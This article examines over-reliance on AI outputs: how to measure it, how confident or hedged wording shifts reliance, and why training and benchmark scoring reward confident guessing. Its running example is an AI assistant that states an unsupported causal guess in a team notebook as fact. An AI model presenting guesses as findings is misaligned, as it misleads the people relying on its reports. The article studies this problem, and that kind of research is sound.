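# Over-reliance on confident AI outputs, and showing facts before inferences in shared analytic workspaces

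## What is over-reliance, and how is it measured?

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or depending on an AI system more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers have mostly studied it in one person answering one question at a time, with one piece of advice on each. It is less clear-cut when several people work on the same material.

A shared analytic workspace is a notebook, document or board in which several people, and now AI systems, build one analysis. A common example is a Jupyter notebook, which combines code, its results and written notes. Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks an AI assistant to look into product returns, and the assistant adds two sentences to the team's notebook: "The return rate rose from 4.1% in February to 6.3% in March. The new packaging supplier caused the rise." The figures are correct, but the supplier did not cause the rise.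 The shop had lengthened its return period from 14 to 30 days, and the data table has no column for that. The assistant states both sentences as fact, so a colleague who reads the notebook accepts the explanation and forecasts what the shop would save by going back to the old supplier.

The sentence about the return rate is factual content because a reader can check it directly against the data, the code or a source. The sentence about the supplier is inferred content because the AI's conclusion goes beyond what those can confirm. Causes, forecasts and guesses at a colleague's intention are also inferred content. Other sentences are often harder to sort than these two. In a small 2026 interview study, data analysts asked to see the facts first. We need a way to count the colleague's mistakes to find out whether that would have helped her.

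### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is a person's attitude towards the AI, while reliance is what the person does with its output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank advisor but follows the advice anyway because it still looks like the best option. Someone can also trust an advisor in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

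Trust in an AI and reliance on it are loosely correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at r = 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. If analysts report trusting their assistant a little less, that is therefore only weak evidence that they have stopped accepting its errors.

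Expressed confidence is the degree of certainty an output conveys through words, numbers or visual cues. An unqualified statement conveys a good deal of confidence, and adding a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" lowers it. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. When calibration is good, about 70% of the claims marked "70% sure" turn out to be true.

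Confidence expressed in words is harder to score than a percentage. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) has coders grade each answer on a three-level scale of verbal uncertainty, then compare how often right and wrong answers contain hedges. The paper also reports how well the wording predicts error as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the wording separates wrong answers from right ones perfectly. The shop's two sentences would score 0.5, because their tone doesn't help a reader tell which one to doubt.

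### Two error rates

At Microsoft, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers and described over-reliance as users starting to accept incorrect AI outputs. The company's follow-up of 2024, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, covered about 50 papers on generative AI and set the error beside its opposite. Under-reliance is rejecting an output that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting the correct outputs and rejecting the incorrect ones. Each error gets its own rate:

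- over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs shown
- under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / right outputs shown

The denominators differ, and an example shows why that matters. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with a single right answer, and gets 80 right. Ana accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. She corrects 3 of the 6 wrong answers she rejects. Ben, who is warier, accepts 60 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, and corrects 7 of the 14 wrong answers he rejects. Whenever either of them rejects a right answer, they lose the point, because any replacement is wrong.

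| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs rejected and corrected | 3 | 7 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 30% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 25% |
| Final score | 79 | 67 |

A researcher who reported only over-reliance would count whatever made Ben wary as a success. Yet he finishes 12 points behind Ana, and both finish behind the AI alone, which scores 80. Ben rejects 8 wrong answers that Ana accepts, but he corrects only half of the errors he catches, so this gains him 4 points. He loses 16 points by rejecting right answers that she keeps.

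In general, with R right and W wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate o, an under-reliance rate u, and a share c of rejected wrong outputs that the person then corrects:

score = R(1 − u) + W(1 − o)c

The person outperforms the AI alone only if W(1 − o)c is larger than Ru, that is, if the errors she corrects outnumber the right answers she rejects. Ana corrected 3 errors and rejected 4 right answers, while Ben corrected 7 and rejected 20. Even if Ben had corrected all 20 of the AI's errors, he would only have matched it.

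The value of wariness depends on how good the AI is at the task. If the AI were right on only 50 of the 100 questions and both people kept the same rates, they would tie at 55, ahead of the AI. With a worse AI, Ben would win. The score also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. Where accepting one error does far more harm than discarding one right answer, as with a wrong drug dose, Ben's habits could be better even with a score of 67. Judging a design therefore requires both rates and some idea of how much harm each kind of error does.

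Published studies often fall short of this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour. Of these, 13 reported over-reliance as a metric, while only 8 reported under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 recruited laypeople or crowd workers, so their numbers may not apply to professional analysts.

Combining both errors into one score creates another problem, because the score can rise without any sign that people have become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised an overall score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could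 easily explain.

### What the person would have answered alone

Ana accepted 76 right answers, but she may have known most of them already. Acceptance rates cannot separate a person who recognises good advice from one who happens to agree with it. For this reason Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then show the advice, then let them revise. They set aside every case in which the person's first answer and the advice coincide, and compute two ratios from cases of disagreement:

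- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer / all cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer / all cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong

A value of 1 on both measures would be ideal. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

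Suppose Ana had written down her own answers first, and had been right on 60 of the 80 questions that the AI got right and on 10 of the 20 that it got wrong. The 60 questions they both got right don't count toward either measure. On the 20 questions where she was wrong and the AI was right, she switched to the AI's answer 16 times, so her RAIR is 80%. On the 10 where she was right and the AI was wrong, she kept her own answer 3 times, so her RSR is 30%. Of the 14 wrong AI answers she accepted, seven replaced a right answer of her own and so made her result worse. She would have got the other seven questions wrong anyway.

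Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person with the AI does better than either would alone. Ana's score of 79 with the AI is above her own 70 but below the AI's 80, so her reliance doesn't count as appropriate.

Their experiment shows that under-reliance can be a larger problem than over-reliance. About 200 people recruited online each judged whether sixteen hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing a classifier's verdict. In the group that saw only the verdict, RSR was 71.87% and RAIR was 29.59%. These participants resisted most of the wrong advice, but they also ignored most of the right advice that would have corrected a mistake, and their accuracy fell from 55.50% to 53.94%. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had driven the verdict. Their RAIR was higher, at 38.87%, and their RSR of 69.45% did not differ reliably from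 the first group's. Making these participants warier would probably have made their decisions worse. The RSR and RAIR levels are a poor guide to everyday use, though, because the researchers drew equal numbers of reviews from the classifier's right and wrong predictions, while its normal accuracy was 86%.

The ratios can also move in opposite directions, as in the example of Ana and Ben. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised participants' RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features, and lowered their RSR compared with no explanation. The confidence intervals are very wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the rise in RAIR), so the direction of the effects is better established than their size.

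Studies use the same names for different quantities, so comparing their results requires checking the denominators. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements. Ana made this change 7 times in at least 30 disagreements, so her over-reliance by this formula is at most 23%. Dividing by the number of wrong outputs shown gave 70%. Passi and colleagues describe correct AI reliance as any agreement with a correct output, even when the user already had the answer.

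### When an output is partly right

Every formula so far assumes that someone knows the right answer and that each output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Passi and colleagues point out that most if not all studies of appropriate reliance make these two assumptions, and that both often fail for generative AI.

RAIR and RSR do not fit the shop's notebook. The colleague might keep the return rate, soften "caused" to "probably contributed to", and still build her forecast. If the assistant's two sentences count as one output, she has neither accepted nor rejected it. A chatbot may also give arguments for two options and recommend one, and a user can adopt an argument but reject the recommendation it supported. Work with a chatbot runs over many turns of asking, pasting and rewording, so the analyst may never form the answer of her own that RAIR and RSR need as a starting point. An early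 suggestion can also influence which question she asks next. Some questions, such as which group of customers deserves a closer look, have no answer key even in principle.

One solution is to count smaller pieces. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy from a panel of AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as "Extending wifi signal". The study measured over-reliance as the number of impossible suggestions in a person's final list. This works well for lists because each item stands alone. The pieces of an analysis depend on each other, so a forecast based on a false cause could count as one error or two. Measuring how much of the AI's text remains after a person edits it avoids that decision, but it measures only adoption and doesn't distinguish correct text from incorrect text.

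Another option is to judge a person's strategy instead of the single result. Passi and colleagues take this from Fok and Weld, who call it the strategy-graded approach. Accepting an output is appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that kind of task. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999%, it is appropriate for an unsure person to accept the AI's answer, even on the rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. If the notebook's assistant is good at routine calculations and poor at claims about causes, this would mean accepting the calculations and checking the causal claims. Somebody has to know how good the assistant is at each kind of task, and few teams know this for open-ended analysis.

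Researchers can also measure over-reliance by observing how people work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies of language models infer over-reliance from the final result, while fewer examine how thoroughly people read, edit and verify. These behavioral measures suit open-ended work because they don't require an answer key. However, they are indirect, because an analyst can open the data table, find nothing about return periods, and become more convinced about the supplier than before.

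The most workable test for a shared notebook is probably to plant statements that the researchers know to be true or false, then count how many false ones remain in the team's final analysis and how many true ones the team deletes. This measures both error rates statement by statement. It would also count the colleague's mistake, even though nobody asked her to accept or reject anything.

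## Do people rely more on AI answers that sound confident?

People usually rely more on AI answers that sound confident, sometimes by a wide margin. In a trivia game in *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people relied on an AI 95.2% of the time when its reply opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and 9.6% of the time when it opened with one such as "It could be".

That gap is justified if the AI's confident answers are right more often than its hedged ones. Expressed confidence does harm when the AI sounds sure but is wrong, which invites over-reliance, or hedges but is right, which invites under-reliance.

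### What the wording does on its own

Players in the trivia game saw a difficult question and the first few words of the AI's reply, but never the answer. They could rely on the AI, which won points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, or say that they would look the question up later, which scored zero. Each experiment had 50 participants from Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The researchers used the opening phrases that nine language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, produced most often.

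In one experiment, every participant answered 30 geography questions with each of two AI agents. The more confident agent mixed strong expressions of confidence with moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and the less confident agent mixed moderate expressions with weak ones. Participants relied on the moderate expressions 52.4% of the time when the more confident agent used them and 57.4% of the time when the less confident agent did. Readers apparently judge a hedge against how the same AI usually talks, so if an assistant hedged every sentence, its hedges would probably do less to reduce reliance. Participants also rated the less confident agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35), and fewer were willing to work with it again (39.8%, against 74%).

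In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52%, on "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and on "I am certain it's" 96%. The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may reflect only four judgements. The broad ordering is therefore much more reliable than any single rate.

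The shop assistant in the earlier example wrote that the supplier "caused the rise", without any such phrase. Zhou and colleagues left plain statements like this out of their game because people in earlier work rarely overrode them. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, likewise report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on ones with a strong phrase.

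Reliance also depends on the subject. With equally strong phrases, participants relied on strong ones 90.1% of the time for college mathematics and 83.3% for law, and on weak ones 14.6% and 7.3% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people think of AI systems as machines that are good at calculating. If so, readers may give a causal claim in a shared notebook too much credit because it appears next to real calculations, although participants in the game did not judge any causal claims.

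Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" affected reliance on AI less than Zhou and colleagues' main claim suggests. In the 2025 version of their paper, which covers nine studies and 450 participants, they say that emphatic politeness makes people rely 30% more. In the 2024 version, a greeting changed reliance by 1.68% on average. The 30% figure in the 2024 version is a correlation, because it compares participants who differed in how competent they found the greeting agent.

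None of this is yet over-reliance, because the players never saw an answer that could be wrong. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, relying on the AI is the better choice whenever it is more likely right than wrong. Relying on "certain" and passing on "maybe" is then a good strategy, provided the AI uses those words as people do.

### When the sure answer is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants chose an answer alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles and wrong on the other 10. The label fitted the advice on 8 puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. It was reversed on 7 puzzles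 and medium on the other 5.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the label fitted, and by 2 points (with a confidence interval extending down to zero) when the label was reversed.

Both kinds of error contributed. For people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, Fregosi and colleagues report the odds of switching to a wrong answer versus keeping the right one as a ratio of 0.46 under a high-confidence label and 0.14 under a low-confidence one. A ratio below 1 means that keeping the right answer was more common. The high-confidence label made people more likely to give up a right answer, but most still kept it.

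Other people started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice. The ratio of staying wrong to accepting the correction was 0.53 when the advice had a high-confidence label and 5.96 when it had a low-confidence label, so most people rejected the correction when the label was low. In a pilot, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles unaided, so participants probably had many more chances to reject a correction than to abandon a right answer.

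Fregosi and colleagues present the 20-point gain as a benefit of calibration, but it is weaker evidence for that than it appears. Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle in one sequence. The label pointed the right way on only 8 of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, which is close to chance, so nobody in the study worked with a well-calibrated AI. The result mostly shows that people followed the labels and did better on the puzzles where the labels pointed the right way.

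Each label was also tied to particular puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so a puzzle's difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of its label. This may have happened, because the odds ratio for giving up a right answer was lower under a medium label (0.07) than under a low one (0.14). If only the label mattered, the ratio should have been lowest under a low label.

Participants didn't seem to mind the false confidence much. They rated the usefulness of advice labelled high-confidence at 2.48 out of 4, and advice labelled low-confidence at 1.87. Whether the label fitted the advice made far less difference (2.21 when it did, 2.09 when it didn't).

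Rathi and colleagues measured how often real models are confidently wrong, a rate that Fregosi and colleagues had set themselves for the AI in their study. They put 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to three models in five languages, used examples in the prompt to get the models to add a phrase about their certainty, and sorted the phrases into weak, moderate and strong. In English, 11% of the strongly worded answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong, compared with 19% of its answers overall, so strong wording was some indication that an answer was correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the figures were 38% and 41%, so strong wording was almost no indication.

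The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. The participants played a trivia game like the one in *Rel-A.I*, half in English and half in their other language. Rathi and colleagues define over-reliance risk as how often people rely on strongly worded answers multiplied by how often such answers are wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
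| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Reliance on strong wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

By this estimate, out of every 100 answers that GPT-4o words strongly, a reader would accept 7 or 8 wrong ones in English and about 12 in Japanese. Nobody observed those acceptances. The estimate multiplies error rates from exam questions by reliance rates from geography trivia with the answers hidden. It therefore assumes that readers rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, but someone who can see an answer will sometimes notice that it is absurd.

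The reliance rates in the two trivia games also disagree. English phrases of high certainty got 66% reliance from the bilingual participants and between 83% and 95% in *Rel-A.I*. The people, the phrases and the mix of phrases all differed, and neither paper settles which of these mattered. I'd—

tentatively—treat the 95% as the top of a range and not as a typical rate.

### Longer answers

People can also read confidence into the length of an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 paid participants in the United States read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which is the probability the model gave to its answer. Users don't normally see this probability.

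The three models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. On the exam questions, participants' errors came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the explanations' stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and length. Belief rose with each step in stated confidence and with length. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version with no explanation had about 9. The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version with none. If the shop's assistant had added a paragraph on how packaging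 protects goods in transit, the colleague would probably have been surer of the supplier story but no closer to knowing the return period.

These are beliefs, which are closer to trust than to reliance. For the exam questions, participants also had to give their own answer, and in 82% of cases they gave the model's answer.

### When a confidence cue is useful

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It sounds sure on 90, of which 70 are right, and hedges on 10, of which 5 are right. A reader who accepts every sure answer and rejects every hedged one accepts 20 of the 25 wrong answers, an over-reliance rate of 80%, and rejects 5 of the 75 right answers, an under-reliance rate of about 7%.

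Answers that sound confident are right more often (78%) than hedged ones (50%). Whether this difference helps the reader depends on what she can do with a hedged answer. If she discards the hedged answers without replacing them, she ends up with 70 right answers, fewer than the 75 she would get by accepting everything.

Now suppose she works out the hedged questions herself and gets a share p of them right. For simplicity, let p be the same for every question. She has three options:

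- accept everything: 75 right
- redo everything: 100p right
- accept the sure answers and redo the hedged ones: 70 + 10p right

Following the cue beats accepting everything when p is above 50%, and beats redoing everything when p is below about 78%. Outside that range, she would do at least as well by ignoring the cue. The cue gains her at most 2.5 answers in 100, when p is 75%.

Checking the hedged answers looks better when time is short. If a reader can check only 10 answers but catches every error in them, she will find 5 errors by checking hedged answers, compared with an average of 2.5 by picking at random. Checking the hedged answers still leaves the other 20 errors among those that sounded confident.

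### Does more hedging help?

One possible remedy is to make the assistant hedge more often. In this example, the reader accepts answers that sound sure and rejects those that don't. If the assistant hedges 18 more of the same 100 answers at random, the reader rejects 14 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. If it adds the 18 hedges mostly to errors, the reader rejects 15 more wrong answers and 3 more right ones.

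| | Original | 18 more hedges, at random | 18 more hedges, mostly on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure answers, right / wrong | 70 / 20 | 56 / 16 | 67 / 5 |
| Hedged answers, right / wrong | 5 / 5 | 19 / 9 | 8 / 20 |
| Over-reliance rate | 80% | 64% | 20% |
| Under-reliance rate | 7% | 25% | 11% |
| Right answers if she redoes the hedged ones at p = 60% | 76 | 72.8 | 83.8 |

Random hedging reduces over-reliance, but it prevents 4 errors and loses 14 right answers. When hedges appear more often on wrong answers, over-reliance falls much further and 3 right answers are lost.

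Even random hedges help in one case, when the reader does better than the AI anyway. Something close to this happened in a well-known experiment. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer. Participants could use any resource they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers carried a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). The hedges were placed at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

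| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

Accuracy rose by about 9 points with first-person hedges, even though the hedges carried no information. This could happen because people with no AI (last column) answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, mostly by searching the web, while the AI was right on half. Almost anything that made people rely on the AI less would have helped. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges would be more likely to push people away from right answers than from wrong ones.

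The evidence for preferring first-person hedges to general ones is thin. Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges differed reliably from no hedges and general ones did not, but they found no reliable difference between the two forms in either agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the drop in agreement from unhedged to hedged answers was larger for general hedges (84.7% to 70.9%) than for first-person ones (79.5% to 73.4%), though that difference could be chance. First-person hedges did make people less inclined to use the system again, at 2.91 on a 5-point scale against 3.25 without hedges. Designers have nonetheless taken from this study that first-person hedges work and general ones don't. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance, recommends the first-person form, while warning that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's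 users.

Hedges that track the AI's errors should do better than random ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this after the fact by keeping only the cases from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Like the reader with a low p, they could tell which answers to doubt but had no better answers to give.

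The results of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) are less consistent with these findings. Its 192 participants received eight medical questions of the kind Kim and colleagues used, with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Instead of a verbal hedge, three groups saw numerical uncertainty scores for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word, and a fourth group saw none. Scores for the whole answer or for each step lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more, while scores for each word raised agreement. People who saw scores for each step also did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, and may have used the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the three formats reliably improved accuracy.

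This seems to conflict with the finding that hedges reduce agreement, but the two experiments differ in more than whether they used words or numbers. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept whatever confidence scores the model produced, knowing that models often report high confidence in wrong answers, so participants could see a wrong answer presented as 90% likely to be right. They also calculated and displayed the uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences.

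People also disagree about what confidence numbers mean. Fregosi and colleagues used verbal labels partly because some earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was sometimes improved users' accuracy. This can happen when people underuse good advice, as the hotel-review participants did in the study by Schemmer and colleagues. More hedging would make such people even less likely to use it.

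Readers can also get used to hedges. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, and 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak. But the bilingual participants relied on weak phrases more in Japanese than in English, which reduced the protection that the extra hedging should have given Japanese readers. Rathi and colleagues link this greater reliance to ordinary Japanese usage, in which speakers hedge routinely.

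The remedy also needs a model whose hedges reflect its real uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews work in which language models seldom hedged and used hedging words inconsistently. In one study, the models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Asking such a model for more hedges would give something like the random column above. The review also mentions a training method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that brought hedges closer to the model's real uncertainty, which is the kind of change the table's last column requires.

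### From paid quiz-takers to analysts

Most participants in these experiments were paid to answer questions chosen to be too hard for them, which makes the AI's tone unusually important. In the trivia games, players had only the tone to judge by, and they knew that their points did not affect their pay. Inattention is also a problem. Kim and colleagues discarded 252 of 656 completed responses under quality rules they had fixed in advance.

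A working analyst knows the data, can run a query and faces the consequences of the result. On questions she can check, her p is high, and a hedge that sends her to the data table should help her more than it helped the quiz-takers. But expertise may not protect her in general. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it, though their actual knowledge was not tested.

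Other differences point the opposite way. Participants in an experiment have to make a decision about a question on the screen, while a colleague reading a notebook can absorb a sentence without ever deciding to accept it. The AI in three of the experiments was wrong half the time, which gave people a reason to be careful that they wouldn't have with an assistant that is usually right. All the model-written answers and phrases came from systems released by 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models, but people's response to a confident tone is less likely to have changed.

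The effect probably runs in the same direction for analysts, though the percentages probably differ. How much a hedge helps will vary even within one notebook. If the assistant had written "I'm not sure, but the new packaging supplier may have caused the rise", the colleague might well have stopped to check. But the table she opened would have had no column for the return period, so her p for that sentence would have been close to zero.

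## Why do confident answers go unchecked?

In the shop's notebook, the assistant stated a guess about the supplier as if it were a finding, and the colleague didn't check it. Training can explain much of the assistant's error. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen explanations for why people don't check such claims, but the evidence for these is much more uneven.

### How training rewards a confident guess

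Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust the model to answer questions helpfully, often using human ratings or automatic scores.

Some false answers start in pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of such facts wrong. A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Why doesn't post-training teach models to admit ignorance more often?

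Preference training may be one cause. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A bias that many raters share can therefore end up in the language model.

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for such a bias in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Before preference training, the models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and afterwards they did the reverse. The paper also tested a publicly available reward model on short replies about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with a strong phrase such as "I'm certain" scored 0.82, and hedged replies scored −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to state answers plainly, without hedging, as the shop's assistant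 did.

In the rating data behind one reward model, raters mildly disfavoured hedges but did not favour claims of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose, and strong phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). This supports a narrower claim than the common one, repeated in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), that raters often prefer confident answers. Raters may also have been reacting to the quality of hedged answers rather than to the hedges. When researchers asked models to express their certainty on exam questions, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of strongly worded ones. If hedged answers in the rating data were worse too, raters would have rejected them more often even if they didn't mind the hedging.

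*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models by attaching different confidence scores to identical responses. The models consistently favoured the higher score, whether or not raters had originally preferred the response. Quality can't explain this preference, although the finding is limited to numerical scores and small models from 2024.

Tests may also encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it guesses every time, it can expect to score 30 points and make 70 false statements. If it always says "I don't know", it scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

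They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the 30% guess loses 6 points on average and declining becomes the better choice.

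The proof shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual scoring, but not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from that scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a benchmark's scoring rule affects a model directly only when developers also train on the benchmark. For example, when they train on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, any response without the expected number, including an honest refusal, earns zero. Otherwise, the pressure is indirect and comes from developers' wish to top a leaderboard.

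### What current models do when they don't know

Some newer tests do penalise guessing. AA-Omniscience, a factual recall test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In the first results, covered in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis has since listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43.

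Much of that improvement could come from models knowing more, with little change in their tendency to guess. From its description, the net score seems to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, we can use the published figures for Claude Fable 5.1 and for GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis listed earlier, to estimate how often each model declined to answer.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
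|---|---|---|
| Right | 57% | 67% |
| Net score | 20 | 43 |
| Wrong (right minus net score) | 37% | 24% |
| Declined (the rest) | 6% | 9% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 86% | 73% |

When Claude Fable 5.1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about three times in four. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, calls this share the hallucination rate.

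Other models decline to answer far more readily. On a later version of the test, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%. But a low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can reach it by declining nearly everything it is unsure of, including questions it would have got right. In one of the company's lists, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

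Two other benchmarks show both sides of this trade-off. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B matched the reference description equally often (38.8%), but Llama hallucinated on 30% of questions and Gemma on 59%, because Llama declined more often. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in that benchmark. *Know2Guess* (2026) separates questions that a model should answer from those it should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

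Developers can train a model directly to judge when to answer and when to decline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers to each training question and keeping the questions the model could learn from. A mix of wrong answers and refusals could teach it to decline, and a mix of right answers and refusals could teach it to answer. The report says that confident errors fell during training while accuracy on questions the model knew stayed roughly stable. This is a developer's account of its own model, but it suggests that overconfidence is not a fixed property of the technology.

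OpenAI also has a written rule on the matter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in an earlier version, with "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" at the separate user level. The GPT-5.5 column above is better evidence of what readers get, because a rule of this kind records what the developer wants.

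All these tests cover facts that a model either recalls or doesn't. The shop's assistant instead drew a conclusion that its data couldn't support. A model that has learned to decline questions about obscure birthdays may still write in a notebook that one thing caused another when the data don't support that claim.

### Plain statements and polished text

When a person states something without hedging, listeners usually assume she knows it, because people who are guessing tend to say so. Readers may assume the same of an AI system. The best evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements that expressed certainty. The paper concludes that people interpret the absence of a hedge as certainty.

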